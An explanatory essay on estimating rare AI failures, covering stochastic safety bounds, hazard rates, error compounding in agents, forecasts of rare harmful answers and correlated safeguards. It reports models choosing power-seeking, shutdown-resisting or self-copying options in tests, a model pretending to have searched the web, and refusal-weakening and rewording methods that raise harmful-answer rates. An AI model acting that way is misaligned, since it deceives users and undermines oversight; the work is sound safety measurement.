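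They also studied a wheel with spokes but no rim, a common simple model of walking, on a slope that varies at random from one impact to the next. The wheel fails if it stops rolling. Counting every dangerously gentle slope as a failure guarantees an average of only 313 impacts. This figure is low because one such slope seldom stops a fast wheel. A barrier function that accounts for the wheel's speed gave at least an even chance of 12,647 impacts under a simplified description of the noise, but only 50 without that simplification. A numerical calculation put the true average at 643,600.

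Researchers have since looked for tighter limits. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) lets the permitted rise depend on the state. According to *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025), a barrier function is an upper bound on the exact risk that dynamic programming would calculate. Dynamic programming is too slow for large systems. A high limit from the usual certificates doesn't show that a system is dangerous, because a better function might give a lower limit. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) gives conditions that put an upper limit on the probability of staying safe, and so a lower limit on the risk.

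### Running without an end date

For any positive c, the limit B(start) + cT eventually passes 100%. The robot in front of the wall eventually falls, after about 6 million steps on average, so the rising limit reflects a real risk and not only a weakness of the certificate. Without the wall, the robot has a 99.9% chance of never falling.

What matters is how the hazard rate changes over time. If h_t is the hazard rate in period t, then

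P(no failure in T periods) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T) ≤ e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T)).

If the hazard always stays above some positive constant, the sum of the hazards grows without limit and failure is eventually certain. If the sum is finite and no single hazard is 100%, there is a positive chance of never failing. This chance is at least 1 minus the sum, by the union bound.

The table compares three systems, each with a 0.5% hazard in its first year. The last has h_t = 0.01/2^t, like the 1% budget that halved every year in the first section.

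| Hazard in year t | Risk over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 0.5% divided by t | 1.5% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 100% |
| 1% divided by 2^t | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

In the second row, the hazard falls toward zero, but too slowly for the sum to be finite, so failure is certain in theory. However, the risk would take about 10⁶⁰ years to reach 50%, so an operator planning for the next few decades would be right to treat the second and third systems as very similar.

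The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) states that if a system's rules don't change and its safe states form a closed and bounded region, its chance of staying safe forever is zero from every starting point unless the region contains an *absorbing set*. An absorbing set is a group of states that the system never leaves once it enters.

A proof in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) starts from the highest chance of staying safe forever that any state offers. Every state that can follow a state with this chance must have the same chance, because the chance now is the average of the chances one step later, and none of those can be higher. A system in one of these states therefore always moves to another of them and never becomes unsafe. The theorem doesn't apply to the robot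 without a wall, which has no absorbing set, because the robot's safe region is unbounded.

Absorbing sets are rare in machines exposed to noise. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) points out that if normally distributed noise is added at every step, the chance of permanent safety is zero, since a large enough push will come sooner or later. A small modelling error can also give a model an absorbing set that the real machine lacks. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) shows that a limit on a model's error per step doesn't, in general, limit its error over an infinite horizon. For example, a robot parked near a cliff is safe forever in a model where it never moves, but if something in fact knocks it off the cliff with probability one in a billion per step, it will eventually fall.

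A hazard that falls only because the system has survived so far may fall too slowly to leave any long-run chance of survival. For the observer who started with the Beta(0.5, 9.5) belief about SketchyBot, the hazard in month t is 0.5/(9 + t). These hazards sum to infinity, so this observer expects a failure eventually. The long-run chance of survival is π, the probability that the system has no dangerous fault, and for this observer π is zero.

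The yearly hazard falls only if operators remove dangers faster than use grows. If the number of episodes doubles every year and the yearly hazard has to halve, the probability of harm per episode must fall to a quarter of its value each year, reaching about a millionth of its starting value after ten years. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take about a million times as many trials without a failure, while the number of episodes per year would have grown only about a thousandfold.

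Removing faults from the system also doesn't reduce hazards from elsewhere, such as sabotage, power failures or mistakes in updates. If any of these keeps the yearly hazard above a fixed positive level, the sum of the yearly hazards over an unlimited future is infinite, however good the system becomes. Retiring the system on a fixed date and leaving it unable to do harm brings all later hazards to zero.

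## Long tasks by language-model agents: whether errors per step are constant and independent

Studies of long tasks show how errors accumulate in real AI systems. They measure whether a language model completes a task correctly, not whether it causes harm, and most of the failures they record are harmless. But failures are frequent enough for researchers to check whether the error rate per step stays constant and whether one error makes another more likely.

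### The compounding-error argument

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In a debate at New York University in 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that such models are doomed for this reason. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

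(1 − e)ⁿ.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), which disputes the argument, illustrates it with a 1% error rate per token. The chance of a correct answer would be 37% after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and the model never corrects a mistake. As with a history-conditional bound, the formula doesn't need full independence, only that the chance of an error at the next step is e after any run of correct steps. But because LeCun's argument predicts failure, that chance must be at least e.

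A model that makes an error on 1% of steps has a 37% chance of reaching a correct answer after 100 steps. If it corrects nine out of ten of those errors, the chance rises to 90%.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* also argues that errors occur mainly at a few key tokens, where the model makes a real choice. This makes long answers more reliable than the original formula predicts only if key tokens become rarer as the text gets longer. If 10 of the first 100 tokens have a 10% error rate and the others have none, the average is still 1%, and the chance of a correct answer is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, close to the 37% the original formula gives. If the next 100 tokens contain only two more key tokens, the chance falls to 28%, while the original formula gives 13%.

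### Half-lives on METR's tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by the time a person needs to do it. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each model has a constant hazard rate, meaning that a model that has not yet failed is equally likely to fail in each minute of human working time. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life. A model with a half-life of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

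This predicts how long a task can be at any other success rate:

80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32.

For 99% success, a task can be only about a seventieth as long as the 50% horizon. When Ord wrote, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 15 minutes at 80% success and 59 minutes at 50%. The ratio of the first horizon to the second, about 0.25, was close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

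A constant hazard fits Claude Opus 4.5 much less well. On its older set of tasks, METR estimated the model's horizons as 27 minutes at 80% success and 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.09. A constant hazard that gives 80% success at 27 minutes would give only 9% at 4 hours 49 minutes. Other models on the same tasks are closer to the ratio of 0.32 that a constant hazard predicts. Zhao (2026) fitted curves to METR's data in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, and these imply ratios of 0.27 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.29 for GPT-5. On METR's newer set of tasks, the fitted ratio is 0.25 or less for nine of the ten models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes.

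In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his hypothesis. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, with

P(success on a task of length t) = e^(−(t/s)^k).

Here s sets the time scale, and k sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord was puzzled that the estimated k for Opus 4.5 was similar to that of other models. A Weibull curve through both of its horizons would need a k of about 0.48.

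A falling curve of this kind doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose that every task has a constant hazard, but a quarter of the tasks at each length are difficult, with a half-life of 16 minutes, and the rest are easier, with a half-life of 8 hours 14 minutes. The success rate is then

0.25 × 0.5^(t/16) + 0.75 × 0.5^(t/494), with t in minutes.

This gives a success rate of 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes, which match the two horizons of Opus 4.5. The hazard is constant within every task, but the average hazard falls from 1.2% per minute at the start to 0.14% at the 50% horizon. It falls because the agent has failed nearly all the difficult tasks by then, as the most dangerous systems had failed under the Beta belief about SketchyBot. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

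Zhao proves that the success curve alone can't determine how the hazard changes within a task. Any curve of the type METR fits is compatible with a hazard that rises within each task, and most of the measured ones are also compatible with a constant hazard. Repeated runs of the same task give more information. If the hazard is constant within tasks, two runs of a 30-minute task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally difficult 60-minute task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long run succeeds. If the hazard falls within tasks, the second half hour of the long run is less risky than a second short run, so the chance that both short runs succeed should be lower.

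In METR's older data, Zhao found that for each of the five strongest models, two runs both succeeded more often than one run at twice the length. The hazard may rise within a task, or tasks may get harder for agents faster than the human time suggests. The newer data are less clear, because the result disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that people were timed on. Neither dataset gives clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. The analysis assumes that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, which the data can't confirm. It is also a preprint by a single author who relied heavily on AI assistants.

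Runs aren't independent draws from one success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. Repeated runs of a few tasks are therefore weak evidence about new tasks.

Estimates are least certain at very high success rates, which matter most for safety. Ord reports that Hamilton's and METR's curves fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the length of task a model can complete with 99% reliability differ by a factor of 20.

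### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested models on long tasks in which every step was easy. They gave each model a list of 100 words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result.

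The first turn was a poor guide to later turns partly because it was easier. The total starts at zero, so the model only has to look up a number. Models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or add two of them. The difficulty came from combining lookup and addition while keeping a running total.

Error rates also rose as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of mistakes, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so the length of the text was one cause. The largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, remained almost perfect in that case. But even these models made more mistakes as the share of mistakes in the earlier answers increased.

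Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. It probably happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) suggested something similar after finding that models predicted the last digit of an answer better when the earlier digits were correct.

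Models trained to reason at length before answering didn't show the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting older turns helped the other models, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on those turns. In more realistic tests of agents, Sinha and colleagues judged that 20% to 48% of failures resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. They caution that deciding which steps are wrong in such tasks is often subjective.

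Self-conditioning begins only after a first mistake, so it affects how many more follow and not the probability that a run contains at least one. But the first mistake may be harmless, such as misreading a file name. If a series of harmless mistakes makes an agent more error-prone in general, a first *harmful* action also becomes more likely. A bound on harm that developers establish only on histories without mistakes would not account for this increase.

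### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). For a 95% chance of making every move correctly, the error rate has to be about one in 20 million per move. The model they used, GPT-4.1-mini, made an error in roughly one move in a thousand.

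They asked a fresh copy of the model for each move and showed it only the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position. They then sampled answers to the same question until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each vote is wrong with probability e, independently, and that there is only one possible wrong answer. A vote that the wrong answer wins has k more wrong votes than right ones. Swapping "right" and "wrong" throughout gives a vote that the right answer wins, and that is more probable by a factor of ((1 − e)/e)^k. Adding up all such pairs gives

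P(wrong answer wins) / P(right answer wins) = (e / (1 − e))^k.

With e at one in a thousand, each additional vote of lead makes an error about a thousand times less likely.

| Lead required | Error rate per move | Chance of a million correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real voting) | 1 in a thousand | About 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system solved the puzzle without an error.

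The calculation assumes that errors are independent both across moves and across votes on the same move. The total chance of an error would stay small even without independence across moves, because the union bound just adds up the moves' error rates. But errors in votes on the same move do have to be independent, because the method multiplies their probabilities, as aircraft engineers do for failures that have to coincide. If the model favored the same wrong answer over the right one on one move in a million, the chance of a perfect run would be about 35% at best, and taking more votes would make the wrong choice on those moves more certain.

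Meyerson and colleagues checked for such shared errors. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong both times. By the rule of three, this shows only that double errors occur on fewer than about 0.03% of moves, while the rate would be 0.0001% if errors were independent. The full run was a better test. With independent errors, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most, but the number was much higher when the researchers kept very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. They therefore discarded both kinds of answer, which removed some but not all of the shared errors. On one move, the model repeatedly mistook the bottom disk of a stack for the top one, and the correct answer needed 18 votes to win.

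The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The prompt contains a strategy that always works, so each move requires little information and has one right answer. A program can tell whether two answers match. The fresh copies don't see earlier reasoning, which leaves little room for self-conditioning, and the error rate hardly changed with the number of disks. Work such as investigating a disease or running a business doesn't divide into a million such steps. Voting may also help less when the samples share a long history. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, a majority vote improved results only slightly. Votes from different models would help only to the extent that the models don't make the same mistakes.

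### From short tasks to long ones

The table shows how the result over 1,000 steps changes when the error rate isn't constant or errors aren't independent. In every row, the average error rate on the first step is 0.1% before any recovery. The row on earlier mistakes uses a formula from *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026). The formula illustrates the effect but isn't based on measured rates.

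| How errors arise | Chance of at least one lasting error | Average number of lasting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, independent | 63% | 1 |
| One task in ten has a 1% error rate per step, the others none | 10% | 1 |
| The rate rises steadily from 0.1% to 0.3% as the text grows | 86% | 2 |
| Each earlier mistake adds 0.2 percentage points to the rate | 63% | 3.2 |
| The agent repairs 90% of its errors | 10% | 0.1 |

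A developer who measured a rate of 0.1% on the first few steps and assumed it stayed constant could therefore overestimate or underestimate the total. The last row is less reassuring for harm than for ordinary errors, because an agent can correct a wrong sum but often can't undo a payment or recover deleted data.

More short tests don't remove the uncertainty about longer tasks. If an agent completes 10,000 different ten-step tasks without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.03% per task with 95% confidence, or an average of 0.003% per step. If this rate held for all 1,000 steps of a longer task, the probability of failure would be at most 3%. But every test ended at step ten, so the tests provide no direct evidence about the other 990 steps.

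## Rare harmful answers across very large numbers of queries

A developer may test a language model on a few thousand queries before release, after which people may send it billions of queries a day. A harmful answer too rare to appear in the tests can appear many times in the first week, even if every conversation is short.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare harmful answers from a small test in which none has occurred. Their method, developed mostly at Anthropic, relies on the fact that language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a query 9,999 times and answer it harmfully once. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the probability that one answer to it shows the behaviour being tested for. With only one answer per query, a tester can't distinguish a safe query from one that gets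 a harmful answer 1% of the time. These queries have different elicitation probabilities, which can therefore be used to measure how close a test came to failure.

### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries:

- The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
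- The *aggregate risk* is, as before, the probability of at least one harm, here with one answer to each query.

If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

This formula assumes that the answers are independent once the queries are fixed. That assumption is easier to defend here than for aircraft parts, because the software draws new random numbers for each answer. Dependence between uses comes mainly from the queries, for example when many people send the same one.

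### Extending the ten highest scores

All three forecasts depend on the most dangerous queries, which a small test set is unlikely to contain. The method estimates their elicitation probabilities in five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of the m queries in the test set.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test set scores at least as high. For the highest score this share is 1/m, and for the tenth it is 10/m.
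4. Plot the logarithm of the share against the score and fit a straight line to the ten points.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, read off the score there, and convert it back into a probability. This is the forecast of the worst-query risk for n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the largest of many values follows one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line in step 4 nearly straight at high scores. They support this assumption with the results and an analogy to how language models improve with training, but they don't prove it.

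Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth most dangerous has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Between the two, queries become ten times rarer and the size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third each time queries become ten times rarer.

| Rarity of the query | Elicitation probability | Source |
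|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 6.5% | Forecast |

If the line holds for all rarer queries, the average elicitation probability is about 1.3 in a million. About 90% of it comes from the most dangerous 0.1% of queries, and the test set contains only about one of those. The aggregate risk is 0.13% for another 1,000 queries and 12% for another 100,000.

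One test result can change the forecast a great deal. If the most dangerous query in the test had an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, a line through the same two ranks would give 0.03% for the one-in-100,000 query, a fiftieth of the earlier forecast. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues still list it as a limitation.

### How accurate the forecasts were

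The main experiments used requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries on each topic. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 of these queries, then compared the forecasts with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

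Generating enough answers to measure very small probabilities would have taken a lot of computation. Most of these experiments therefore defined the elicitation probability as the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated without generating any answers. This understates the danger, because a model can give the same information in many other words. For behaviour frequency, the researchers used the probability of a key word within that sentence, which tends to be higher.

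The baseline, called the *log-normal* method, fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set, so the many ordinary queries determine its forecast for the few dangerous ones. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Ten highest scores | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
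| Behaviour frequency, dangerous information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous information | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.0 | 4.1 |

For dangerous information, the forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% of cases when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these errors involved probabilities so small that the forecast and the true value differed by less than two percentage points.

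Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it because it makes a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time, so this one tends to overestimate the risk.

The rows on misaligned choices come from an experiment with ordinary uses, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions where one option meant seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The researchers used 100,000 versions of the system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives a model) for fields such as sales and medicine. The error in worst-query risk is small partly because, on some questions, a prompt in the test set had already produced the bad choice. On questions where none had, the error rose to 0.19, compared with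 0.28 for the log-normal method. Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does in open-ended work.

A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 queries, and an answer counted as harmful if it contained the key word. Forecasts of the worst query's risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst gave errors of a factor of 3. When the worst query's risk rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in deployment, the forecast predicted this three times out of four.

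Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether the cheaper Haiku or the more capable Sonnet should write attack queries on a fixed computing budget. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the choice made more than a 100-fold difference, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time.

### When differences between queries matter

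Two populations of queries can have the same average elicitation probability and still carry very different risks. In a *uniform* population, every query might have an elicitation probability of one in a million. The average is the same in a *concentrated* population where one query in 100,000 has a probability of 10% and the rest have a probability of zero.

If each query is a new, independent draw and the model answers it once, only the average probability of a harmful answer, p̄, matters. The probability that n queries all get safe answers is (1 − p̄)ⁿ in both populations. The populations behave differently when queries are repeated.

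| Use of the model | Risk, uniform | Risk, concentrated | Average number of harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million random queries, one answer each | 63% | 63% | 1 in both |
| A thousand random queries, 1,000 answers each | 63% | 1% | 1 in both |
| The most dangerous query, 10,000 answers | 1% | Practically 100% | 0.01 if uniform, 1,000 if concentrated |

In the second row, repetition lowers the concentrated population's aggregate risk because a thousand queries rarely include a dangerous one. When they do, about a hundred harmful answers follow. Harmful answers bunch in the same way when copies of a system fail together.

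The third row describes deliberate misuse. Someone who finds a query that works can repeat it or publish it for thousands of others to copy. The relevant average must therefore weight each query by how often people send it, and attackers send dangerous queries far more often than chance would. A limit of one in a million for the average query is also not a history-conditional bound, because in the concentrated population, once a query has produced a harmful answer, the next answer to it has a 10% chance of being harmful, 100,000 times the average.

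Forecasts based on the ten highest scores would also fail in the concentrated population. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no dangerous query, and every elicitation probability in it would then be zero. The method works only if danger rises gradually from ordinary queries to the worst ones.

Some language model failures are highly concentrated on particular inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models several school mathematics problems, each in about 100,000 versions with different names and numbers. In one problem, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. In another, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's errors occurred when an area was 35. Majority voting, which removes only random errors, made the pattern stronger. These were arithmetic errors, and harmful answers may follow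 a different pattern.

When failures are concentrated in certain inputs, measuring their rate can also take fewer queries. Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around ten million random queries. Kim and colleagues used a small first sample to learn which input values cause errors, tested those values more often, and corrected the estimate for the oversampling. In the best case, this reduced the number of answers needed by a factor of 156.

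### Asking the same question ten thousand times

When people repeat a query, the randomness in the model's answers determines the risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, without tricks to get around refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it chose words at random according to their probabilities and answered each request 10,000 times, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. The share rose from 1.0% to 27% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 18% for Olmo-3-7B.

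A separate model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes add up too. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests sampled 10,000 times each would appear to have produced harm even if none had. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make errors.

To avoid generating 10,000 answers to every query, they use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to weaken its tendency to refuse, collect answers from this unsafe version, and give each answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. Suppose the original gives a certain harmful answer with probability 1/10,000 and the unsafe version gives it with probability 1/2. Each occurrence then has a weight of 1/5,000. Out of 500 answers about 250 are harmful, and the weighted average is

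250 × (1/5,000) / 500 = 1/10,000.

Direct sampling would probably have found no harmful answer in 500 attempts. In the researchers' tests, importance sampling matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Its estimates are accurate on average, but a single estimate can be far too low if the original model gives kinds of harmful answers that the unsafe version rarely gives. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering.

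Small changes in wording had large effects on the probability of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping nearly the same meaning. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% in the most dangerous rewording. Direct sampling confirmed the pattern. With 100 answers per request, 11% of a subset of requests drew harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B in their original wording, and 61% did in their most dangerous rewording. A limit on the probability of harm for one exact query therefore offers little protection against a user who rephrases it.

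Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst case among new queries. If F is the share of tested queries with an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, then

P(at least one of n new queries is above the threshold) = 1 − Fⁿ.

This is the product formula again, with 1 − F in place of the probability of harm. It worked well when Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the other 70%. But they split the reworded requests at random, so most original requests probably had versions in both parts, which made the test easier. The formula also gives zero for any threshold above the level of the most dangerous query tested. Estimating the risk beyond that level requires an assumption about rarer queries, such as Jones and colleagues' straight line. Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using their own estimates in place of the probability of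 one specific sentence.

### Forecasts, confidence bounds and proofs

Jones and colleagues' results are forecasts. A forecast can extend far beyond the test data with little extra effort, but it gives no limit on the error that holds with a known probability. Jones and colleagues propose adding uncertainty estimates in future work.

If a million random queries produce no harmful answers, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the average probability of a harmful answer is below three in a million per query. This bound holds whether the risk is spread evenly across queries or concentrated in a few, but it limits only the average. Up to three queries in a million could still produce a harmful answer every time.

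A proof leaves no statistical doubt if its assumptions hold. Dalrymple and colleagues asked for a proven upper bound on the probability of harm, but *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound, for one fixed query. It treats all possible answers as a tree that branches at each token. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities along the way. A search program looks for branches that lead to harm and adds up their probabilities. The true probability of harm can't be below this sum, because any branches the search missed could only add to it.

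For one harmful request to Llama 3.2 3B, the proven lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer was about 4 in 10 million. Nazeri and colleagues also calculated a statistical upper bound, using a standard method similar to the rule of three. Generating the same number of tokens produced only about 70 complete answers, none of them harmful, so the upper bound was 5.2%, more than 100,000 times the lower bound. The test counted an answer as harmful if it contained one of a few listed terms, so the proof's value depends on how well those terms identify harm.

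A lower bound can show that a model is not safe enough, but not that it is safe. To prove an upper bound by the same search, the program would have to count every unexplored branch as harmful. To prove a limit of one in a billion, it would have to check answers that together account for all but a billionth of the total probability. This is usually infeasible with tens of thousands of possible tokens at each of 128 steps, and even a successful proof would cover only one query.

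### When the queries change

Jones and colleagues state that their experiments vary the number of queries between test and deployment, but not the kind. They also made forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many queries as they tested, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much. They suggest that developers draw test queries from past use or a small public trial, but note that attackers may adapt to a model and that people may find new uses for a more capable one.

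A model's probability of giving a rare bad answer can differ greatly from one set of queries to another. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models give extremely long or repetitive answers to prompts made by turning random numbers into sequences of tokens. The method breaks a rare event into more frequent steps, so that a probability of one in a thousand becomes three successive steps of one in ten. The estimates for a given model varied substantially with the way the prompts were generated. Eshra and colleagues warn that these probabilities are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

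OpenAI tested how well it could forecast a new model's misbehaviour in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and later in real conversations with the new model. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but the worst one for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. In that case, the model used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35 per 100,000.

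To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with real conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. The queries now matched, so any remaining error had to come from other differences between the simulation and the real product. Those differences caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. The change in queries between two successive models therefore caused only limited error, at least for ordinary ChatGPT users. Williams and colleagues caution that this may not hold when a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't. For all 20 categories together, their forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

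Williams and colleagues' simulation is also too small to reliably detect the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but would occur about a hundred times in a billion real ones. Williams and colleagues suggest testing more of the riskier conversations and then correcting for their overrepresentation, much as Kim and colleagues do. That could reveal rare failures in the kinds of conversation people already have, but not failures that only new uses would produce.

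## Backup programs and AI models that fail on the same inputs

A designer who can't make one safeguard reliable enough may put several in a row. Suppose that a language model refuses harmful requests, a filter screens its answers, and a second model reviews whatever the filter lets through. Each of the three misses one harmful case in a thousand, and harm occurs only if all of them miss the same case. Multiplying the miss rates gives

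1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000,

the same figure as the limit for a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner. By the rule of three, testing each safeguard separately would take only about 3,000 harmful cases.

The multiplication is correct only if the safeguards miss cases independently. Without that assumption, the chain rule gives

P(all miss) = P(model misses) × P(filter misses, given that the model missed) × P(reviewer misses, given that both missed).

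The filter therefore needs a miss rate of one in a thousand on the cases that got past the model, which may be unusually hard. A designer who doesn't know how the safeguards' failures are related can only rely on the miss rate of the best single safeguard. Here that is one in a thousand, a million times higher than the product of the miss rates. The union bound doesn't help because it limits the chance that at least one of several events happens, while harm here requires every safeguard to fail.

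### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Taking a majority vote among separately written programs, mentioned earlier for flight software, is called *N-version programming*. The Airbus A310 used two separate programs to control its slats and flaps. Predictions that such systems would be highly reliable assumed that the programs would fail independently.

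Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 yes-or-no results was wrong. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million such inputs represent about 20 years of operation.

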